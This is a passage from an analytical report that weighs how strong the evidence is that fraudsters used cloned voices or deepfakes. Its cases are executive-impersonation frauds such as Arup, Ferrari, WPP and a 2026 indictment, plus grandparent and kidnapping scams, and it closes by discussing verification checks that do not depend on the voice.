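Even if the voice was a clone, it only introduced the deal and, along with the emails and the letter, made the "lawyer" credible. The "lawyer" then asked for the money, as the "secret agent" had at Crédit Lyonnais. A 2026 indictment over a $129 million executive-impersonation fraud describes a similar script. Bateman had suggested that a convincing cloned voice could in some cases remove the need to hack or fake an executive's email, but the fraudsters in the suspected cloning case used both a voice and emails.

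The voice mattered more in the British fraud, where it had to convince the executive and hurry him into paying. The email apparently contained little beyond the bank details. In both cases the criminals still needed accounts to receive the money and a way to move it on.

### Proving that a voice was cloned

A victim who recognised the caller's voice can show that the imitation worked, but that doesn't reveal how the fraudster produced it. The value of this testimony depends on how much more often people recognise a clone than a human impostor, and on how common each kind of call was to begin with:

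odds of a clone given recognition = odds of a clone beforehand × (chance of recognising a clone ÷ chance of recognising a human impostor)

In the listening experiment by Barrington and colleagues, clones passed as the same speaker 7.5 times as often as chance soundalikes did, which is a generous estimate of the ratio in brackets. If, for illustration, fraudsters in 2019 made 20 such calls in their own voices for each call with a clone, the victim's recognition would raise the odds of a clone from 1:20 to 7.5:20. A human impostor would still be nearly three times as likely.

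The true ratio in 2019 was probably lower, because clones were worse and a practised mimic should do better than a chance soundalike. At a ratio of two, the caller would be ten times as likely to be a human as a clone. But the starting odds of 1:20 could be too low for the British case. A fraudster without cloning software might avoid a target who had often spoken to the boss, so clones would make up a larger share of the calls to such targets.

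On this evidence, the British caller was more likely a human mimic than a clone, though a clone remains possible. The odds are closer to even in the $35 million case, mainly because the police may have had evidence that wasn't in the filing. Both estimates are rough, and a single recording or a suspect's computer could overturn them.

Many later accounts describe the cloning with much more certainty. ICAEW's 2025 article presents both cases as established examples of cloning. It also attributes the acquisition story from the $35 million case to the British fraud, in which the executive was told to pay a supplier to avoid fines. Most articles about these frauds rely on the same insurer and court filing, so people who have seen several may think there is more evidence than there is.

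Better evidence would include a recording that experts can test, files on a suspect's computer, or a cloning company's records of who copied which voice. Voicemails are useful because they leave a recording. The security firm Nisos wrote about a suspected deepfake voicemail. Fortune (2021) reported that a drug company's finance chief had approved a $200,000 transfer that February after hearing a voicemail that seemed to be from his chief executive, about a verbal contract that needed urgent funding. A follow-up email from the chief executive's account said he would be out of town and unreachable, which discouraged the finance chief from calling to check. Fortune described the voice as a clone, but the finance chief spoke anonymously, and control of the email account might have been enough to carry out the fraud without the voicemail.

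Listening alone will now rarely settle whether a voice was cloned. In December 2025, an expert argued in Fortune (2025) that voice clones had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", with natural pauses and breathing noise.

### Why there were so few cases before 2023

Reports of other suspected clones were rare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Audio is the Next Social Engineering Tool* describes a July 2019 warning from Symantec about three cases in which criminals had used fake audio to trick senior financial controllers. One of the companies lost millions of dollars. Symantec did not name the companies and would not tell the Washington Post whether the British energy firm was among them, so that firm's case may be one of the three.

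A lack of tools doesn't explain this by itself. In 2019, the start-up Lyrebird let anyone clone a voice for free from a minute or more of speech. Deeptrace found custom voice cloning advertised at $10 per 50 words, so a 500-word script would have cost $100, a trivial expense for a fraud worth €220,000. In 2021, according to Biometric Update, a biometrics company warned that criminals were sharing cloning tools on the dark web, though companies that sell security products have an interest in such warnings.

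The poor quality of cloned voices probably held criminals back more than the price did. Shintre thought that some fake voices would not fool a listener in a "calm, collected environment". Holding a conversation through one was also awkward, so a criminal who bought a clone in 2019 might have found it less useful than an accomplice who was good at accents.

Poor detection must have hidden some cases as well. Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, said in 2019 that earlier AI frauds might have gone unreported or that authorities might have failed to detect the use of AI. Of the two best-known cases, one came to light only because an insurer publicized it, and the other only through a request for bank records. Companies may prefer to keep quiet about such losses, and prosecutors can charge someone with fraud without showing how they imitated a voice.

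A little evidence suggests that there were not many hidden cases. Kirsch was interested in AI fraud and his employer, Euler Hermes, insured against it, yet he told the Wall Street Journal that the company had dealt with no other claims for losses from crimes involving AI. That is only one insurer's experience at an early date. Poor detection can also inflate the count, because victims and investigators may mistake a good human mimic for a clone.

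Many criminals probably didn't need cloning. BEC losses reported to the FBI doubled to $1.3 billion in 2018, the year before the British case. Bateman noted that skilled impersonators could already mimic voices and use urgency to cover their mistakes. He also thought cloned calls would take more work than existing methods such as mass email phishing, since a criminal had to plan each call and control it personally. Amann said hackers were more likely to adopt AI if it made their attacks more successful or profitable. Before 2023, it often wouldn't have done either.

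A rise in reported cases after 2023 would not by itself show that the poor quality of cloned voices had been the main obstacle, because greater publicity would also have led more victims and police officers to suspect a clone.

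## Arup's $25 million loss in 2024 and the attempts that failed

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting with fake colleagues. The evidence for this case is much better than for the suspected voice clones of 2019 and 2020, because the police, the Hong Kong government and the company have all described what happened.

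### How the fraud unfolded

In mid-January the finance employee received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. Kong reported in *Everyone looked real* that the message called for a secret transaction. The employee had doubts but agreed to join a video meeting. According to China Daily (2024), his suspicions faded when he saw the finance chief and several colleagues on the screen.

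The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* gives the fullest account of the meeting. The employee was invited to an encrypted call with four to six staff. The supposed finance chief spent most of the call giving investment instructions, told the employee to send money to various accounts, and left in a hurry. Police said everyone on the call except the victim was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting.

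Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, the design magazine Dezeen reported. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Police described the case publicly in February without naming the company, and Arup identified itself as the victim in May, the South China Morning Post reported.

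### Was the meeting live?

In a written reply published as the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators in June 2024 that, according to police, the meeting in the Arup case was pre-recorded and the employee and the fraudster had not interacted at all. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. Many people still remember the case as a conversation with deepfakes, and Shuman Ghosemajumder described the fakes as "interactive" in Inc. magazine in 2025.

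The police version is more credible because police investigated the case and their account explains the hurried exit. It is still partly inference. The payments, accounts and messages leave records, but the government's reply says only that police "believed" the criminals had made the meeting from public video clips and the finance chief's voice. In February, acting senior superintendent Baron Chan also said "I believe" the fraudster downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices, according to Tech Monitor. The reply mentions no surviving recording or seized software. It also doesn't explain the one-to-one video calls, so some of the contact may have been live.

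Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, pointed out that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that scammers pretend to be very busy so that victims won't ask questions. A recording can fool someone who expects only to listen, even for a whole meeting, so the criminals didn't need real-time voice conversion.

The Arup fraud is the clearest case so far of synthetic media convincing a victim. The first message made the employee suspicious, but the video meeting persuaded him. Human impersonators would have struggled to do this. The gang that posed as France's defence minister had to disguise one man with a silicone mask, and impersonating several familiar colleagues on screen would have required several masks and several good mimics. But the faces probably mattered at least as much as the voices, so we can't tell from this case what a cloned voice would have achieved by itself.

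The criminals also used older methods. Arup's chair wrote in the company's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that they had used "fake voice, signatures and images". He did not say what the signatures were for, but they could have helped to satisfy whatever approvals the payments required. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), and stressed that nobody had broken into the company's systems. He later tried, out of curiosity, to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes and the result was not very convincing.

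### What became of the money

Arup seems to have absorbed the loss. Arup (2024) reported that the fraud and associated costs came to £25.4 million in the year to March 2024. The stolen HK$200 million was worth about £20 million, so the associated costs were roughly £5 million if none of the money was recovered. The company hired outside experts to investigate and to review its financial controls.

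Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the following year record no further cost and do not mention recovering any of the money. The relevant note states only that the review was complete and that management considered the fraud an isolated incident, although the trade magazine Building reported that the accounts treated the incident as resolved.

Police had made no arrests when they publicised the case in February 2024 and were still investigating that June. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of an arrest or of recovered money.

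The same government reply describes a smaller fraud that used almost the same method. On 20 May 2024, three days after newspapers named Arup, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a fake British finance chief. A video meeting of nearly 30 minutes followed, and the impostor told the employee to send nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000) to a local account. Police believed that, as in the Arup case, the suspect had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

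### Three companies that did not pay

Other companies faced similar attempts in 2024 and lost nothing, even though the imitations were reportedly good.

The Guardian reported in May 2024 that fraudsters had targeted a senior manager at the advertising group WPP. They opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of Mark Read, then its chief executive, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. In the meeting they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another executive, while someone posing as Read typed in the chat. They asked the manager to set up a new business, hoping to get money and personal details.

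WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the manager, but did not say what had given the fraud away. In his warning to colleagues, Read told them to be suspicious of requests for passports or money transfers, and of any deal that nobody else knew about. He added that a photograph on an account does not prove who owns it. The unfamiliar WhatsApp account and the strange request were therefore both reasons for doubt, though it's unclear which was decisive.

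More is known about the attempt on Ferrari that July, which Bloomberg reported. An executive received WhatsApp messages from someone claiming to be Benedetto Vigna, the carmaker's chief executive. They came from an unfamiliar number and asked for help with a big, confidential acquisition. The impostor then called, said the number was different because the matter was sensitive, and spoke about a currency transaction that the deal required. The voice had a convincing southern Italian accent.

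The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and said that he needed to identify the caller. He asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The unusual phone number and the intonation had made the executive suspicious, but the question exposed the fraud. A better voice clone would not have helped the caller, because he did not know the answer.

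A voice-cloning attack on the cloud-security company Wiz failed because employees noticed that the voice sounded wrong. Wiz's chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, told a TechCrunch conference in October 2024 that dozens of employees had recently received a voice message that seemed to come from him. The attackers wanted login details rather than a payment. They had cloned his voice from a conference talk, but Rappaport gets nervous when he speaks in public and sounds different on stage, so the clone didn't match the voice his employees knew.

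This was a lucky defence. The clone may have been an excellent copy of the recording, and attackers who had found a clip of Rappaport chatting might have done better. The defence also depended on employees knowing his everyday voice. A supplier who knew him only from conference talks might have found the same message convincing.

### The fake Italian defence minister

In early February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff rang some of the country's richest business people. They said the government needed about €1 million to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East, and the Bank of Italy would repay it. The BBC named Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada among the targets. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is the only one known to have paid.

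Moratti sent nearly €1 million and later said it had all seemed real. Crosetto wrote that he learned of the scheme when a friend called to ask why the minister's office wanted his phone number, and another businessman told him he had already sent money. Crosetto alerted the authorities. Within about a week of his announcement, Reuters reported that Italian police had traced almost all of Moratti's money to an account in the Netherlands and frozen it.

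Press reports attributed the minister's voice to AI, but there is no public forensic evidence for this. The story resembled the one the fake Le Drian had used ten years earlier. If the voice in the Italian case was a clone, the fraudsters used it to repeat a scheme that had already worked without one, and they made much less money than the earlier fraud had.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Channel | Voice or video | Check that mattered | Money lost | Money recovered |
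|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Messages, email, video meeting | Both | Contact with headquarters, after 15 transfers | HK$200 million | None reported |
| WPP, reported May 2024 | WhatsApp, Teams meeting | Both | Staff vigilance; details undisclosed | None | Not applicable |
| Ferrari, July 2024 | WhatsApp, phone call | Voice | Private question | None | Not applicable |
| Wiz, autumn 2024 | Voice messages | Voice | Staff knew his everyday speech | None | Not applicable |
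| Crosetto, February 2025 | Phone calls | Voice | Contact with the real minister; police freeze | Nearly €1 million sent | Almost all frozen |

Three of these five attempts failed, but that is not a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate, because the public usually hears about a failure only if the company or someone inside it chooses to talk. Wiz sells security, so the story did its reputation no harm, while Ferrari declined to comment on Bloomberg's report. The failures that reach the press are also likely to be the ones that make a good story, such as the one with the question about the book.

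Companies hide successful frauds too. Greig told the World Economic Forum that frauds like Arup's are more common than many people realise, and Ghosemajumder quotes him as adding that organisations "choose to hide it". Large losses are harder to hide because they tend to involve the police and may appear in the accounts. Published losses are therefore probably larger than the typical loss, and we can't tell from the published cases how often a cloned voice works.

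Hong Kong police have recorded few deepfake scams. The government told a legislator that police had received three cases since the start of 2023, one of which involved swapped faces in loan applications. The legislator had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in such scams in the city. The government later reported three cases for January to November 2024. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports none among 11,565 technology crimes in the first five months of 2026. These figures include only frauds that someone both reported and recognised as deepfakes, but they still make it hard to believe that the Arup method quickly became routine in Hong Kong.

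Large executive impersonation frauds continued. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* reports that a senior director at a multinational sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* described a loss of $36.3 million, larger than Arup's. The fraudsters posed as the chairman on WhatsApp and invented an acquisition, the same pretext used in the $35 million case of 2020. Neither headline account attributes the loss to a cloned voice.

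The five cases show where each attempt succeeded or stopped. Ferrari's caller and the Wiz messages failed because their targets didn't believe them, though for different reasons. The fraudsters who targeted WPP never got the manager to comply, but it isn't clear from the public account whether the manager believed them at first. Moratti believed the caller and paid, but the fraud failed when police froze the money. Only the Arup fraudsters got through every step. A good imitation helped in all of these attempts but was never enough by itself. That is weak evidence against the last-bottleneck claim, since a capability could greatly raise the number of successful frauds while many attempts still failed.

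### Checks that do not depend on the voice

Companies can defend themselves without teaching staff to recognise synthetic speech, which most people do badly. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) recommends agreed safe words, call-backs to numbers verified in advance, and decision trees for high-risk situations. Hong Kong police suggest testing callers through the content of the conversation, and asking people on video to turn their heads so that staff can look for distortions. The head-turning test would have immediately exposed a recording like the one used against Arup, but it will become less useful as live video fakes improve.

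A private question works against a recording, which cannot answer, and against a live impostor who doesn't know the answer. The question only works if the answer isn't on social media or in an email account that the fraudster might have hacked. Ferrari's question was good because it concerned a recent, trivial conversation between two people. A fixed safe word is easier to organise across a company, but staff may forget it or reveal it to an outsider in a careless message.

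A call-back check is more reliable because it replaces the suspicious channel. But the employee must be willing to ring a very senior person about a supposedly secret matter. This is why so many of these frauds begin with a confidential deal, which gives the victim a reason not to ask anyone else. If every large or unusual payment required a call-back, a junior employee could check without accusing the boss of being an impostor.

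The Arup employee's contact with headquarters was effectively a late version of this check, and it exposed the fraud only after the fifteenth transfer. A call before the first transfer would have prevented the loss, and a call right after it would have limited the loss to about HK$13 million, based on the average transfer size.

Requiring a second approver helps only if that person checks the request independently. Suppose a fake meeting has a 30% chance of deceiving each approver. If they investigate separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance of deceiving both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second approver simply trusts the first, the chance stays at 30%. If both attend the same fake meeting, it falls somewhere in between, probably closer to 30%. The Arup fraudsters invited other employees to their meeting and forged signatures, so a process that relied on another attendee's approval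 or a signature could also have failed once the first employee was deceived.

Once a company has sent a payment, it depends on its bank and the police to recover the money. Moratti's money was still in an account that police could freeze. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how officers in the two cities retrieved the proceeds of a separate "digital impersonation" scam in March 2025. Arup's money went to five accounts over several days, and the criminals had up to a week to move the earliest payments before anyone contacted the police.

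## The $129 million executive-impersonation case charged in 2026

The strongest evidence for a surge in executive impersonation fraud comes from a case that has not yet come to trial. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They accuse the three men, who are presumed innocent, of working with others to imitate chief executives and lawyers with AI, and of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. The alleged total is about five times what Arup lost, and it allegedly came from one group repeating one method.

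The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" because that is now the US administration's term for AI. Police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in Britain on 7 September. Rivera (2026), in *Clonaban voces de CEOs con IA y ahora enfrentan la justicia*, reported on 9 November that all three were still in custody in Europe, awaiting extradition to the United States. None appears to have been extradited by early December.

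### The alleged method

The scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes how it allegedly worked. The group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes their face. They then told the employee to contact another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm working on the same deal and told the employee where to wire the money.

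Fraudsters had used the same two-part script at Crédit Lyonnais and in the $35 million case of 2020. The script suits a cloned voice because the fake chief executive only has to introduce the deal before the "lawyer" takes over, so the employee has little time to notice a flaw or ask an awkward question.

Prosecutors say Soall mostly played the supposedly British lawyers. He allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026), the script was designed to convince victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Talking to colleagues would have exposed many of these frauds within minutes.

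It is less clear whether the lawyers' voices were artificial. The journalist Jonathan Greig wrote in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal* (2026) that the men used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. The Associated Press also reported that they used AI to impersonate attorneys, but when describing the calls it mentioned AI only for the chief executives. A handwritten script suggests that Soall did the talking himself, though he could have used real-time voice conversion to change his voice. He would have had little need to unless the employee knew the real lawyer or had looked up a recording.

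Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that the fraudsters also sent some messages through electronic-signature services such as DocuSign. Edelson describes an attempt in October 2024 on a large New York investment firm. An employee received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a non-disclosure agreement, and was then told to contact a lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson does not mention a call in the chief executive's voice. If there was none, the message and the fake lawyer were enough to convince the employee.

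### Moving the money

Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a detailed summary of the press release, lists nine countries where the conspirators controlled accounts: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They allegedly converted the payments they received into cryptocurrency to hide the money's source and ownership.

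Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds. They quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered money since 1994, had moved more than $400 million in the previous three years and was "number one all over the world" among professional launderers. (Jonathan Greig gives the $400 million as the total since 1994, but Edelson and Bot Mutiny both give it as the three-year total.) A New York court convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008.

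A launderer has reason to exaggerate, since he is selling a service. But if the boast is roughly true, Hazan was moving about $133 million a year, while the alleged fraud brought in about $77 million a year. He would then have had other customers, and the group could have used a laundering business that didn't depend on voice cloning.

### The six listed losses

Prosecutors have itemised the losses of six victims, identified only by location and industry.

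| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total | $31,943,796 |

The six listed losses average about $5.3 million and make up a quarter of the alleged $129 million, so about $97 million came from victims who are not on the list. The press release also gives a lower but compatible figure of "more than $100 million" in its opening paragraph. The public cannot yet check either figure.

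Three of the six victims handle other people's money for a living, so they presumably had better payment controls than a typical company. These controls may not have helped much because the person requesting the payment was a real employee with the authority to make it. To the sending bank, the transfer could have looked like any other large business payment.

The losses are much larger than in many email frauds. The U.S. Department of Justice has described a $215 million BEC scheme with about 1,000 victims, in which criminals hacked email accounts, studied the owners' business contacts and sent fraudulent messages. That is about $215,000 per victim, roughly a twenty-fifth of the average for the six companies. Voice cloning might explain part of this gap by helping fraudsters take on richer targets, an effect Murray and colleagues call target uplift. But the gang that impersonated Le Drian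 took an average of about €18 million per victim without cloning.

### What "thousands" of targets means

The success rate can only be estimated, because neither the number of victims nor the number of targets is public. If the unlisted victims lost as much on average as the listed ones, there were about 24 victims in total, and if the unlisted victims lost $1 million each, there were about 103. Assuming "thousands" of targeted companies means at least 2,000, the success rate was at most about 1.2% in the first case and 5% in the second. With 5,000 targets, 24 victims would mean a rate of about 0.5%.

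Some reports have confused targets with victims. The Free Press Journal's *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers* described the men as defrauding thousands of companies. If even 2,000 companies had paid, the unlisted ones would have lost less than $49,000 each on average. That is possible but would be odd for a group that took millions from every victim on the list.

A low success rate per target is also weak evidence of how well the voices worked, because most targets may have ignored the first email and never heard a voice. Suppose the group emailed 2,000 companies, 100 employees agreed to a call, and 24 of them paid. The success rate would be 1.2% per company but 24% per call, and only the second figure could reflect the quality of the imitation. If the same 24 payments had come from 1,000 calls, the rate per call would be 2.4%, and the cloned voices would look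 much less impressive.

The figures suggest that the group didn't need much automation. Two thousand companies over 20 months is about five per working day, which a few people could contact by hand. The group took about $64,500 for every company targeted, enough to justify spending hours on each one. Saving on callers' wages would have made little difference to a fraud this profitable, although Heiding and colleagues thought the main danger of AI voice phishing was its low cost.

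### Did the group need cloned voices?

The best argument that cloning was essential is the number of people the group had to imitate. The Le Drian gang approached more than 150 targets as the same minister, so its performer had only one role to practise. A group that targets thousands of companies has to imitate a different chief executive for each. No small team of human mimics could learn that many voices, male and female, in a wide range of accents. With cloning software, the group would need only a recording of each person, which is often easy to find for the head of a large company.

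The timing also fits what the last-bottleneck claim predicts. The alleged scheme began in July 2024, about a year and a half after ElevenLabs opened its speech tools to the public, and it brought together people who apparently already knew how to run a con and launder money. But the date would mean much less if the same people had already been running similar frauds for years in their own voices.

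This argument also assumes that the employees knew their chief executive's voice. Many accounts staff at a large hospital system probably didn't, so cloning would have helped mainly with those who did, and on video calls, where a stranger's face would have exposed the fraud.

The fraud may instead have succeeded mainly because of skilled callers and launderers. The published evidence is more specific about them than about the AI. Prosecutors have a handwritten script and a launderer's own words, but as Bot Mutiny points out, they have not named the AI tools or explained how the imitation worked. Nothing they have published shows that victims would have refused to pay without the AI-assisted call, which Rivera calls the decisive step. None of the three defendants is publicly accused of being the group's AI specialist. Edelson reports that Sheetrit runs a marketing company and lists AI among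 his business interests, but his alleged role was laundering.

The choice of defendants is weak evidence, though. Bank transfers leave records that investigators can follow, so launderers may be easier to catch than whoever made the clones. The indictment also refers to other conspirators, and one of them may have produced the voices.

If Hazan really had as much laundering capacity as he claimed, the group could have laundered more than it stole, so a more convincing voice would have increased its profits. An experienced gang might therefore benefit more from cloning than an amateur who has nowhere to send the money.

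Cloning probably increased the amount the group took, mainly by letting it approach companies where employees knew the boss's voice or expected to see a face. Cloning is less likely to have been essential, since the fake lawyer, the secrecy and the foreign accounts had all worked before. Even if the whole $129 million depended on cloning, it was taken over 20 months and equals only about a tenth of the BEC losses reported to the FBI for 2018 alone. One group's success isn't enough to show that this kind of fraud has surged.

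### What a trial could settle

The most useful evidence would be a record of all the group's attempts, including the failures. Suppose 60 employees spoke to a cloned chief executive and 15 of them paid, while 60 similar employees dealt only with emails and the fake lawyer and 12 of them paid. Cloning would have raised the success rate from 20% to 25%, so it would have helped but hardly been essential. If only two employees in the second group had paid, cloning would look decisive. The comparison would be less reliable if the fraudsters had saved the clones for their most promising or most suspicious targets.

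Recordings and software accounts could show whether the group used cloned voices in live conversations or only played prepared speech, as police believe happened at Arup. Subscription dates could show when the group started using a cloning service. If its income jumped soon afterward, with the same callers and launderers as before, that would be much better evidence than the start date in the indictment.

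Victims could say how well they knew the chief executive's voice and when they stopped having doubts. The case that cloning was essential would be stronger if several gave accounts like that of the Arup employee, who lost his doubts during the video meeting, and weaker if they had already decided to help after reading the email. Their memories may be unreliable, since falling for advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for an email.

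The group's accounts might also show how much it paid for each person's work. The conspirators allegedly converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency and then shared them. If, for example, the launderers took 40% and the person who cloned the voices got a few hundred dollars per job, cloning was probably easy to replace or buy elsewhere. But that gap wouldn't show that cloning was unimportant, because a cheap tool can still be essential and a launderer's share includes payment for the risk of arrest.

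Much of this evidence may never become public. Prosecutors don't need most of it to prove fraud, and if the defendants plead guilty there will be no trial.

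## Family-emergency calls with and without a cloned voice

A cloned voice should matter most when the listener knows the real voice well, as a parent or grandparent does. If the lack of a convincing voice was holding back any kind of telephone fraud, it was most likely holding back family-emergency fraud.

### Calls in which the family suspected a clone

The best-known victim, Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, paid nothing. On 20 January 2023 she answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter Brie, who was away on a ski trip. According to Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony*, the voice said, crying, that she had messed up and that bad men had her. A man then took over, threatened to kill Brie if her mother called the police, and demanded $1 million. Courthouse News reported that he lowered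 the demand to $50,000 but told DeStefano to bring it in cash and travel in a van with a bag over her head. Another mother helped her reach her husband, who found Brie safe in bed. The ordeal lasted about four minutes, according to MeriTalk.

DeStefano described the call to a US Senate subcommittee that June. The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists her as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", but the idea that AI was involved came from a bystander. According to her testimony, quoted in the Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot*, a mother who had rung 911 told her while the man was still on the line that the operators knew of a scam that used AI to copy relatives' voices. DeStefano didn't believe it, because she had recognised her daughter's sobs as well as her voice. The police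 later called the incident a prank because no money had changed hands, so they probably never investigated how the caller had produced the voice.

The sobbing does not fit well with a cloned voice. Brie had no public social media accounts, though she had given interviews about school and sports. A scammer who cloned her voice from those interviews would have had to synthesize the crying, at a time when cheap public cloning services were only just appearing. The scammer could instead have used an accomplice who could cry convincingly, which would have required no recording of Brie.

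The Washington Post's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023) describes calls to two Canadian families. Ruth Card, 73, of Regina heard from a man who sounded just like her grandson Brandon and said he was in jail without his wallet or phone. She and her husband withdrew C$3,000, the daily maximum, and hurried to a second branch for more, where the manager stopped them. Card recalled him saying that another customer had received a similar call and learned that the uncannily accurate voice was fake. The article appeared in March 2023, but Card had already told her local newspaper about the call in 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its tools to the public. A human impostor is therefore the likelier explanation.

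Benjamin Perkin's parents lost C$21,000 (about $15,450). A fake lawyer spoke first, telling them that Perkin had killed a US diplomat in a car accident. He then put "Perkin" on the line to say that he loved them and needed the money. A few hours later the lawyer called again to tell them how much, and they paid through a bitcoin terminal. They found the call odd but still felt that they had spoken to their son. Perkin had posted YouTube videos about snowmobiling, so a fraudster could have found a recording of him, but nobody has shown that one did.

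In St. John's, Newfoundland, a group of older people lost about C$200,000 over three days in early 2023. One woman lost $58,000. CBC News blamed AI-generated voices of their grandchildren, according to *Is that you, dear?*, an essay from EAPON, an Ontario organisation that works against elder abuse. That June, the Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Warn of Return of Grandparent Scam to the Province* (2023) attributed the calls to a criminal network using "sophisticated research and technology", which could mean cloning or just good call lists and false numbers. A court later convicted Charles Gillen, who had collected the cash from victims' homes, but his conviction does not establish how the callers made the voices. VOCM, a local radio station, put the total in his case at more than C$100,000 from over a dozen seniors in two provinces.

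Police in Gander, also in Newfoundland, were more definite about a call in October 2023. The RCMP (2023), Canada's federal police, believed the caller had "used technology to mimic the voice of the grandchild", though they gave no reason in their notice. A second man posed as the grandchild's lawyer, and someone collected bail money from the victim's home. When the fraudsters called back for more money, the victim became suspicious, checked the story and went to the police, who arrested a man when he came to collect it.

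Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, received her call on 9 July 2025, according to the Albany Advertiser. FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* describes a hysterical voice, imitating her daughter's, that said the daughter had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A "public defender" took over and asked for $15,000 in bail, which Brightwell handed to a courier at her home. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025) adds that the man told her not to tell the bank what the money was for. A later caller said that the unborn child had died and asked for another $30,000. Before Brightwell paid the second sum, a family friend got her real daughter on the phone.

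Neither station reported how long the crying voice spoke, and they disagree about whether the call seemed to come from the daughter's own number. Detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI. Brightwell based her belief on what she heard, telling WFLA, "I know my daughter's cry."

The longest call was a fake kidnapping on 14 May 2026, which Del Mastro (2026) describes in *The Worst Day of My Life*, a statement to a US Senate committee. It lasted five and a half hours. A man rang her in Martinez, California, and said he had her daughter. She then heard her daughter's voice crying and apologising. The man said he worked for a drug cartel and wanted $20,000. Del Mastro and later her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico in four payments, while the caller listened to everything they did. About four hours in, the daughter's voice returned and said "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". A second, harsher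 man then came on the line, and the couple sent the last $1,200.

The caller finally said he had released the daughter at a supermarket. She wasn't there, so Del Mastro rang her and found her at work. Police were investigating when Quigley (2026) first reported the case in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*. That October, Fortune published *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), which presented the cloning as fact.

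| Case | What the family heard | Who did the rest | Paid | Basis for suspecting a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStefano, January 2023 | Sobbing and pleas for help | "Kidnapper" | Nothing | Recognition; a remark passed on from 911 |
| Card, 2022 or earlier | A request for bail | No second caller reported | Nothing | Recognition; a bank manager's story |
| Perkin, reported March 2023 | A short plea | "Lawyer" | C$21,000 | Recognition |
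| Gander, October 2023 | A request for bail | "Lawyer" | One undisclosed sum | Recognition; police belief |
| Brightwell, July 2025 | Crying and a story about a crash | "Public defender" | $15,000 | Recognition |
| Del Mastro, May 2026 | Crying, then a sentence hours later | Two "kidnappers" | $5,400 | Recognition |

No public account of these six cases includes a recording, a seized computer or a cloning company's records. The last two are the most likely to have involved a cloned voice, because cloning had become cheap and good by then. But even in those two, the fact that the families recognized the voice doesn't show whether they heard a clone or an actor.

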